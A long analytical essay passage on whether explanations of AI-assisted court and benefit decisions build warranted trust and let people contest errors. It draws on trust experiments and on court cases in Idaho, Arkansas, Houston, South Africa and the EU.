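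In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced a study of how people react to losing such a case. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, the press release about the study, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

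| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

Explanations raised cognitive trust by 1.40 points, a large gain for this field. But on the 1 to 7 scale, where 4 is the midpoint, that moved people from distrust to roughly neutral, and they still leaned towards appealing the decisions. The press release's headline, that people trust such decisions once someone explains the AI, is therefore too strong.

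The press release also doesn't mention any version of the study in which the AI was unreliable or the ruling was wrong, so the results can't show whether the explanations would have raised trust just as much in a bad system.

A fall in appeals is good if the rulings are right, because hopeless appeals cost people money and delay other cases. But if a ruling is wrong, an appeal may be the only way to correct it. Suppose a court issues, with the help of AI, 1,000 rulings against people. Of these people, 50% appeal if they get no explanation and 40% appeal if they get one, whether or not the ruling was right. Suppose also that appeals succeed only against wrong rulings.

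| Effect of adding the explanation | AI that leads to 5% wrong rulings | AI that leads to 30% wrong rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeless appeals avoided | 95 | 70 |
| Further wrong rulings left uncorrected | 5 | 30 |
| Hopeless appeals avoided per uncorrected ruling | 19 | 2.3 |

The last row is (1 − w) / w, where w is the share of rulings that are wrong. Leaving one wrong ruling uncorrected to avoid 19 hopeless appeals may be acceptable for parking fines but not for child custody.

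The explanation could also hide the fault in the worse system. Successful appeals would fall from 150 to 120, and an administrator might think the system had improved, even though the court was making as many mistakes as before.

These appeal rates are invented, because the Dublin study measured intentions, not appeals. Real figures are hard to find. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI in UK justice, found no study of the effects on people whose own cases AI had helped to triage, advise on or decide.

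### Whether people notice bad reasons

An informative explanation would discourage hopeless appeals and encourage deserved ones. For this to happen, people must react differently to good and bad reasons, and experiments give only limited evidence that they do.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that had no basis. They asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. Participants saw the lyrics and could play 20 seconds of each song. After answering, they saw predictions they believed came from an AI system and could change their answers. In fact, the researchers' software chose the predictions so that half were right, no better than chance.

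Half of the participants also read an explanation of each prediction. For each explanation, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and had ChatGPT explain the prediction as if that line had influenced it most. For one Austrian song, ChatGPT's explanation said that a line about having thought it was too late showed "determination and perseverance" that would appeal to audiences.

On a trust scale from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 among people who had read the explanations and −0.55 among those who had not. But people with explanations did not follow the predictions more often. When a prediction contradicted their answer, both groups switched to it about 8% of the time on average.

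Only 31 people completed the trust questions, and the difference in trust could easily be due to chance. The comments on the explanations are more informative. Of the 23 people who commented on how plausible the explanations were, only two called them implausible. Nobody pointed out that some explanations included praise for the singer's delivery, although the researchers had described the system as using only the artist, country and lyrics.

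People may miss bad reasons because they barely read them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 283 people's predictions about whether students at a Portuguese university would graduate or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion and chose again. The suggestions were right in 11 of the 15 cases. One group got no explanation, while the others saw the main factors behind each suggestion highlighted in the student's data, shown in a bar chart or described in text.

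In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. As a test, the researchers also hid in one explanation an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw it did not follow it. They had little reason to read closely, because this was the easiest case and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Across all cases, people spent about half as long on their second choice when the AI agreed with them. A claimant whose income is at stake will probably read more carefully, but a caseworker with a long list of claims may not.

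If participants could tell good suggestions from bad ones, then when the AI disagreed with their first choice, they would switch to its answer much more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| Text explanation, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text explanation, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
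| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Overall, people did somewhat better than chance at choosing when to switch. But among those without AI experience, text explanations were almost as persuasive for wrong suggestions as for right ones. These subgroups were small, and the researchers did not test the differences between them statistically.

The three types of explanation contained the same kind of information, but only text and bar charts clearly made people switch more often than no explanation did. This suggests that the format accounted for some of the effect. However, the text and bar chart groups took part in a later round with a differently built AI, which could also explain the difference.

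People who know a subject should find it easier to recognize bad advice. Janssen, Hartog and colleagues tested this in *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020), using applications for asylum and residence permits in the Netherlands. Participants read the relevant law and decided 30 cases. Some worked without an algorithm, while others saw suggestions either from a set of rules they could inspect or from an opaque machine learning model that showed only its level of certainty. Half of the suggestions were wrong.

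| Average number of correct decisions out of 30 | No algorithm | Opaque model | Visible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Experience | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |

The participants with "experience" had applied for a Dutch residence permit, and were mainly international students, not immigration officials. When the rules were visible, they still got an average of 2.7 cases wrong. If all those mistakes came from following wrong suggestions, they accepted about 18% of the wrong suggestions they saw.

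Among people who had an algorithm's help, those with experience made about three more correct decisions than those without experience. People who could see the algorithm's rules made only about one more correct decision than people who used the opaque model, a difference roughly twice its standard error. This gain is still the best sign in these experiments that an explanation can inform people as well as persuade them.

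However, the rules restated the law that participants had to apply, so they may have helped by teaching people the law, even if people didn't examine the algorithm's reasoning. An office could provide the same help with a good checklist and no algorithm.

### Explanation as a sign of respect

The argument so far has focused on how an explanation helps people judge a score, but many people would say its main purpose is to show respect for the person affected. An office that cuts a woman's benefits without giving a reason treats her as a file to process. Giving a reason acknowledges that she can understand the decision and that the state owes her an account of it. She may want that account even if she can't check the model or change the result, just as a patient may want a doctor to explain a diagnosis the patient can't verify.

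The Dublin court study supports this reply. Every participant had imagined losing, yet explanations still raised trust, and feeling respected statistically accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, said that explanations signal that the court "respects people's need to understand". *How Litigants in Dutch Courtrooms Come to Trust Judges* (2024) examines whether litigants in real cases trust judges more when they think the procedure was fair, and argues that the strength of this link depends on the outcome and other circumstances.

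Other studies suggest that respect matters less than the Dublin figures imply. In Pfeuffer's online experiment with 929 people, a favorable outcome was the strongest predictor of whether people trusted an AI system that allocated resources and thought it fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked people to evaluate hearings before human and AI judges. People thought the human judges were fairer, mostly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they expected them to listen better. Some of the apparent effect of respect may therefore come from a belief that a court that explains its decision has decided correctly.

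None of this refutes the reply, because someone can care most about winning and still care how the court treated her when she lost. This concern about treatment gives agencies a good reason to explain their decisions, even if explanations raise nobody's trust.

Respectful treatment may justify more trust in officials, but it is poor evidence that their process is reliable, because they may be using a faulty model in good faith. Yet the largest gain in the Dublin study was in people's confidence that the process was reliable.

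Respect also requires honesty. If Southfield's officials knew that 95 of every 100 flagged claimants were innocent, sending the claimants the standard letter would be a way of keeping them quiet. To respect them, the office would have to tell them how often the model is wrong, which would probably lower their trust.

### An experiment that would measure warranted trust

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, describe one standard for a whole system: people should trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. An experiment could apply this standard to explanations by giving people a good or a bad model, with or without an explanation.

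Predicting which students will drop out would be a suitable task, because people get about 70% of cases right on their own. Researchers could build a sound model that is right 90% of the time and a faulty one that is right 50%, then randomly assign participants to four groups, each seeing one of the models with or without an explanation. Each explanation would have to describe its model faithfully. Participants would not learn whether their decisions were right until the end, so they could not judge the model from its results.

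The researchers should measure people's behavior as well as their stated trust. In a study of 300 people, Spillner and colleagues found that stated trust correlated only weakly with following an AI's suggestions. Explanations raised stated trust only when people had to commit to an answer before seeing the suggestion, so all four groups would need to follow the same procedure.

*The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026) measured trust more strictly, as the share of decisions that people handed to an AI without seeing its answer. The study asked 360 people to classify 20 mushrooms as edible or poisonous, or to let the AI decide. A right decision earned 15 points and a wrong one lost 10 or 25, depending on the group, and the points affected people's pay. The share of decisions they handed over often differed from the trust they reported.

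With the larger penalty, a decision that is right with probability p earns this many points on average:

15p − 25(1 − p) = 40p − 25

A participant who is right 70% of the time earns 3 points per case by deciding alone. Handing the case to the sound model earns 11 points, and handing it to the faulty one loses 5. Someone whose trust was fully warranted would hand every case to the sound model and none to the faulty one.

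The effect of an explanation on warranted trust is the amount by which it widens the gap between the two models:

(sound − faulty, with explanation) − (sound − faulty, without explanation)

The next table shows how two explanations might perform, with invented results.

| What people see | Cases handed to the sound model | Cases handed to the faulty model | Gap, in percentage points | Average for both models |
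|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 40% | 0 | 40% |
| Explanation that only persuades | 60% | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| Explanation that informs | 60% | 25% | 35 | 42.5% |

The persuasive explanation raises average trust by 20 points and the informative one by only 2.5, but the informative one is far more useful. Researchers who looked only at average trust would prefer the persuasive explanation, and if they tested only the sound model, the two would look equally good.

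Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment with offensive tweets came close to this design. The gap in stated trust between the 97% accurate system and the 76% accurate one was 0.4 points without explanations and 0.1 points with faithful explanations. The groups were too small to show that the explanations narrowed the gap, but nothing suggests that they widened it.

A new experiment would need more people. If the share of cases people hand over has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 200 participants per group would probably be enough to detect a 10-point change in the gap between the sound and faulty models. Two more groups could see only a track record, such as "right in 90 of 100 earlier cases" for the sound model and "right in 50 of 100" for the faulty one. If this widened the gap more than a list of factors did, agencies would have a reason to put the track record first.

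The same design would work for court rulings. Researchers could show volunteers closed cases, including some that a higher court later overturned, since no court could ethically use a faulty model on real litigants. They would then test whether the explanation made volunteers less likely to appeal the sound rulings and more likely to appeal the wrong ones.

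## Reasons that let people contest a public decision

Someone who appeals a wrong decision needs to be able to explain why it is wrong. Southfield's letter to flagged claimants said only that their claims resembled past frauds, and a claimant can't disprove a resemblance without knowing how the claims were similar.

A contestable explanation lets a person find a wrong input, a wrong rule or a wrong application of the rule, and tells her where to take her objection. Southfield could have written this instead:

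> Our records show that you had two employers in March. We investigate claims from people whose jobs add up to more than 30 hours a week. You can send payslips or other evidence to the review office by June 1. The reviewer can close the investigation, and we will keep paying you until she decides.

A claimant can check each part of this explanation. If her employer merely changed its name in March, the records are wrong. If her two jobs came to 25 hours, the office has misapplied its rule. If the law allows claimants to work 35 hours, the rule itself is wrong. She learns from the last two sentences who can correct the mistake and what happens to her money in the meantime.

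This letter is easy to write because the rule is simple. With a score built from hundreds of variables, the office would have to name the few that mattered most in her case and the value it had recorded for each. She could check those values, but she could hardly judge the rule that combined them.

An explanation that helps people contest a decision also has a different purpose from one that reassures them. In the Dublin court study, explanations made people less inclined to appeal, but a good letter from Southfield should lead more wrongly flagged people to appeal.

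### Idaho's cuts to disability budgets

Idaho pays for care at home for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for an institution. Every year an assessor records each person's needs, and a statistical model called the budget tool converts them into a limit on what the state will spend. In July 2011 the state's health department changed the model. As the Ninth Circuit described in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the fixed starting amount for every budget fell from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. The department also changed the weights on people's needs and stopped counting whether they needed help to move around.

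Many budgets fell that autumn, although the new model could add money to a lower starting sum to reflect a person's living situation. The only explanation in the notices was that the new figure came from an inventory of the person's needs and a review of the file. Recipients could not tell whether the assessor had recorded fewer needs or the department had changed the formula. The librarian has the same difficulty with her two scores, but these recipients stood to lose help with daily life.

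The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a temporary order that restored the old budgets. The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process, meaning a fair procedure, and the court treated continuing benefits as property. An agency must therefore give its reason "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense". The department had argued that people with lower budgets lost nothing until the department refused them a service, and that an appeal might restore the money. The judges replied that the budget capped services, and that people needed the reasons in order to appeal.

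The department then struggled to write an adequate notice. Its 2012 draft came with the person's full calculation and inventory of needs, but the trial judge, Lynn Winmill, rejected it because it did not explain why the budget had changed. The attached documents listed all of the current year's factors without showing what differed from the year before.

In a third draft, the assessor could tick a box to say she had "observed or verified" a change in the person's needs. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, Winmill accepted that the tick was enough if the assessor had seen for herself that a man had become better at dressing. But an assessor who relied on someone else's comments could tick the same box without writing anything more, and the man would not know whose comments to dispute. Winmill rejected this draft too, and suggested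 a separate box for verified changes, with a required explanation of how the assessor had verified them.

### Errors that no individual letter would reveal

The lawsuit also revealed problems with the budget tool's data and testing. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, the department built the model from 733 of the 3,512 past records it started with, about 21%. Many of the others had missing or impossible data, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. Department staff estimated that the tool gave too little to 10% to 15% of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 of the 3,600 people in the program, but nobody had checked the actual number. A manager testified that the department had meant to test the tool regularly but had stopped on legal advice because of the lawsuit.

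Until the department abolished the review, participants could ask for a person to reconsider the tool's figure, and 62% of the reviewed budgets went up. This percentage may overstate the tool's error rate, because people with low budgets had the most reason to ask, but it suggests that the review corrected many budgets.

An accurate letter about one woman's needs could have helped her show that the assessor had misjudged her ability to dress, but it would not have revealed the flaw in the formula. Finding that flaw took lawyers, an expert and the department's data. Reasons for individual decisions are therefore most useful for exposing wrong inputs, since exposing a wrong rule usually requires many cases and someone able to compare them. In a partial settlement, the department agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its budget models.

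The appeal process was little help. Managers could raise a budget only to protect a person's "health and safety", a phrase that no regulation defined, and they gave no reasons when they refused. Hearing officers could send a case back but could not change a budget. When asked how the department made sure that people without family or a willing advocate could appeal, a manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything." Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator.

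Winmill ordered the department to submit four plans within 90 days:

- Participants must be able to see the parts of the assessment booklet that affect their budgets and use them in an appeal.
- Every participant must have a committed, suitable helper before the department confirms a cut.
- The department must define "health and safety" and describe the evidence that would satisfy it.
- The department must improve the budget tool and test it regularly.

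Even with clear reasons, a participant who lacked either a helper or a written standard would have had little chance of winning.

ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that a 2016 class settlement required a new system. It says that Idaho has yet to introduce a fair one and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up progress.

### Home care in Arkansas

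In January 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to set home care hours for elderly and disabled people. Seven recipients alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The news story in Longoni and colleagues' experiment described one such cut.

Two lawsuits challenged different faults. One was brought on behalf of Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. A federal judge ruled that the state could not reduce her care until it issued a notice that adequately explained why, as Davis reports in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. Jacobs died eleven days after the ruling. In the judgment, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, she won on the notices but lost her claim that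 the program lacked standards people could ascertain, and the state could go on using the algorithm.

The seven recipients sued in a state court over how the department had adopted the algorithm. State law requires an agency to give public notice of a new rule so that people can object before it takes effect. In May 2018 the court found that the department's notice had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the change. The court barred the department from using the method for anyone until it adopted the rule properly, as the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* acknowledges. This remedy protected every recipient, while a better letter helps only the people who read it and appeal. It was temporary, however, because the department adopted a new rule and the trial court lifted its order. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019),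 the Arkansas Supreme Court then dismissed the state's appeal as moot.

The recipients' lawyers argued that the state could return to relying on nurses. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the public health program that pays for this care, replied that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*. The agency's objection was reasonable, because two nurses may give the same patient different hours, and the patient may find a nurse's impression no easier to challenge than a formula. But a nurse can respond when a patient mentions something the form doesn't cover.

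Better notices did not end the dispute either. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts* describes a later lawsuit concerning Jacquelyn Dearmore, a 71-year-old with leukemia whose weekly hours of care had fallen from 33 to 24 under a new assessment. Her lawyers alleged that the notices were still inadequate and that the department was cutting people's care while their appeals were pending. A right to appeal does little for someone who can't get out of bed alone if the help stops before the hearing. In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 and change its practices to settle a suit by three recipients who also complained of cuts during pending appeals, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

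### Teachers' scores in Houston

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district judged many of its teachers partly by a score from the software company SAS. The score compared the growth in test results among a teacher's students with the Texas average. The district divided each score by its standard error and sorted the results into five ratings. A teacher at −1.99 was rated "below" and one at −2.01 was rated "well below", although an expert for the teachers called the difference meaningless. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

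*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, describes teacher scores that nobody in Houston could check. SAS kept its code secret from the teachers and the district, and the district did not audit the results. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access than any teacher had. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them, so a teacher might have spotted a child she had never taught. But the district said it would not promptly correct her score because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score.

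The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a drug test. The controllers knew how the laboratory generally worked and could question its director, but they could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court overturned the dismissals. The controllers had an explanation of the process, but they needed the evidence from their own cases. Smith thought the teachers had an even stronger argument in one respect, because drug tests are routine and widely accepted, while experts still dispute whether such scores measure good teaching.

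Smith's decision of May 2017 allowed the teachers' claim about unfair procedure to continue, but it was not a final ruling that the district had broken the law. He also did not require SAS to reveal its code. He wrote that if a public body bases dismissals on a secret algorithm that denies people due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

The teachers lost their other claims, including the argument that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be a rational basis for decisions. Smith held that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The teachers could therefore contest whether SAS had calculated a score correctly, but not whether the district should judge teaching this way. A good teacher with a correctly calculated bad score would have had to raise her objection with the school board or the voters.

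### South Africa's relief grant

Even a decision based on correct facts and a correctly applied rule can be wrong. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with no income and no other grant. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes how the state vets applicants. Under regulations passed in April 2022, people could apply only online. Software checked their bank accounts and government databases, and in many cases the regulations treated the result as final.

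The check could count any bank deposit as income, so an applicant who had borrowed money from a cousin or was holding it for a neighbor could appear to have earnings. A letter stating "you received a deposit on March 3" would have been true but little help, because the problem was what the rule counted as income. She needed a way to challenge the rule itself, as did the English students whose grades depended on their schools' past results. Applicants could also appeal only online, which was an obstacle for anyone who couldn't afford phone data.

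The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. We can't tell from that drop how many people the system wrongly refused, but the government's own estimate of the target group was about 18.3 million, more than three times as many as it was then paying.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants began challenging the process in court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorized the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected applicants' rights to equality and social security. Gaffley stresses that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful, but that the state should monitor whether they meet constitutional requirements. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court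 of Appeal scheduled the hearing for August 25, 2026.

### What European law requires

The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a significant decision about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had judged the customer's credit too weak.

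The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not use them. The judges suggested that it might be enough to state how far the result would have changed with different personal data.

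That suggestion may require too little of companies. A customer who is told "With a higher income, you would have passed" does not learn from this that the firm recorded the wrong income. To contest the decision, the customer would also need the recorded figure, which they should be able to get under the GDPR's general right to see one's own data.

A firm can't refuse to explain a score simply by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interest against the person's in each case. National law can't give trade secrets automatic priority.

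This right covers only decisions made entirely by automated means, so an agency may argue that it does not apply when an official signs the decision. The Court of Justice limited this argument in 2023, when it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. It lets people demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes public benefits, education, employment and migration. The decision must also have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

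Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on listed high-risk systems to as late as December 2027. The proposal would not change the date of Article 86, but it would delay the provision that classifies systems as high-risk. Until that provision takes effect, an agency could argue that Article 86 does not cover any systems.

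In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the foundation Civio access to the source code of BOSCO, software that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, which campaigns for open government, had reported that BOSCO was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount, and had asked for the code. The government refused on grounds of intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court held that these grounds did not outweigh the public's interest in checking how the state decides on a social benefit.

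The Spanish and European rulings are compatible. Code is a poor explanation for someone who has lost a discount, but a group with programmers can use it to find a wrong rule that affects thousands of people. BOSCO is an unusually good case for publishing code because it applies fixed legal criteria. A trained model's code would not include its weights, where a mistake like Idaho's would appear.

### Public registers and individual reasons

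Canada's first federal AI register, released in November 2025, describes 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. Entries have fields for the system's purpose, users, developer and data sources, and for whether it involves a government store of personal information. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analyzed all the entries in *Bureaucratic Silences*. They found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, and that the register obscured the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems require of staff. They warn that such registers may offer "visibility without contestability".

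Unlike a letter, a register can inform people before any decision and show researchers and journalists which systems to ask about. It could also reveal that two agencies use the same supplier. But an entry describes a system, so it can't contain the details of a person's case, such as the two employers in March or the deposit from a cousin. Das and colleagues studied only the text of the register, and a department whose entry has little detail may still explain its decisions well in its letters. A register could help people more if it included the system's error rate, the date of the latest model update and the office that handles complaints.

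Canada's visa system shows how little official documents may help the people they concern. The immigration department uses an algorithm to sort temporary visa applications by risk, which affects how officers handle them. It has published an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose weighted answers place a system in one of four levels, which determine the safeguards it needs. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared this assessment and an official peer review with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

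The documents emphasize transparency and procedural safeguards, but the applicants could not see the reasoning behind their results and tried to reconstruct it by comparing cases with one another. Their experiences also depended on where they came from, although the official account describes one uniform procedure. The assessment did not adequately capture the hardship of the long waits themselves.

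People who post about visas on Reddit are not typical applicants, since someone with an unexplained refusal has more reason to post than someone who received a visa. Posters may also blame an algorithm for an officer's decision. Officers have used another tool, Chinook, that condenses files into a simplified view, and critics have complained of "very generic" refusals that seem unconnected to the evidence. The department maintains that Chinook is a spreadsheet tool and not AI. This distinction hardly matters to a refused applicant, who needs to know which document the officer found unpersuasive.

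### Gaming, secrecy and cost

Disclosing reasons can also help dishonest people avoid detection. If Southfield reveals that it investigates people who report more than 30 hours of work, a fraudster could report 29.

The risk that fraudsters will use reasons to game the model is a much better argument for keeping an accurate model secret than a bad one. Suppose one in five fraudsters who are given reasons learns to avoid detection next time. In Northfield, where 60 of every 100 flagged claims are fraudulent, the office would miss 12 frauds in future, and 40 innocent people would get reasons they could use to clear themselves. In Southfield, where 5 of every 100 are fraudulent, the office would miss one, and 95 innocent people would benefit. An agency that uses this argument should therefore first have to show how often its flags are right.

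An office can also withhold its reasons while it checks a claim, as long as it gives them before it stops payment. It need only disclose the facts that mattered in that person's case, not every threshold. Claimants can still work out more of the rule by comparing letters, as visa applicants do with refusals. But people can work out parts of a secret rule in the same way, and then only the well connected know them.

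Vendors make a related argument to protect their products. The publisher of Idaho's assessment booklet warned that copying would cost it money and encourage "teaching to the test". Participants could look at the booklet but could not copy it or use it at a hearing. Assessors transferred scores from the booklet to worksheets by hand, and an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held that the risk of error outweighed the publisher's concerns. To limit the harm to the publisher, it proposed disclosing only the necessary pages, under an order restricting their use.

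Idaho later considered a different assessment whose publisher also barred recipients from seeing the manual. A judge ruled in 2023 that withholding the manual throughout the process, including appeals, would be unconstitutional, according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023). The state had to allow the manual's release or choose another tool. An agency would do best to settle this before signing a contract, while it can still make disclosure a condition of the sale. Houston could also have required SAS to rerun the analysis whenever someone found a mistake.

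Giving reasons and hearing appeals also costs money, and US courts take this into account. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much a further safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. By that test, a cut in someone's care needs a great deal more explanation than a bill forecast, which needs very little.

Failing to explain a decision is also expensive. In 2016 Judge Winmill awarded the Idaho plaintiffs $400,234 in legal fees, about $111 for each person in the program, not including what the state spent on its own lawyers. He also expected written standards to save money by shortening hearings.

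### Explanations that comply without helping

An agency can comply with a law requiring explanations without helping the people who receive them. Idaho's 2012 notice included the entire calculation but still left people unable to contest it. In the German experiment, a meaningless phrase about "applicable regulations" made refusals seem fairer, so checking whether letters are useful would do little to improve an office's public approval.

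The legal test of whether someone could prepare a defense is useful here because it concerns what the reader can do with the letter. An agency could apply it before sending any letters by giving volunteers a mock file with one planted error, such as a wrong income, a misapplied threshold or an unlawful rule, together with the letter it plans to use. The share who find the error and name the right office to contact would measure how well the letter helps people contest a decision. If most volunteers find a wrong income but almost none find an unlawful rule, the agency would also need outside auditors.

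But volunteers who read easily would give too favorable a result. Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for people in the Idaho program, testified that most of her clients could not read the notice at all. Gathering the documents for an appeal took hours, and the hearing usually took another two to four. Coordinators could claim pay for at most 4.5 hours a month, and none of that was specifically for appeals. For her clients, the most useful part of the court's order was probably the requirement that someone competent commit to helping them before the state confirmed a cut.
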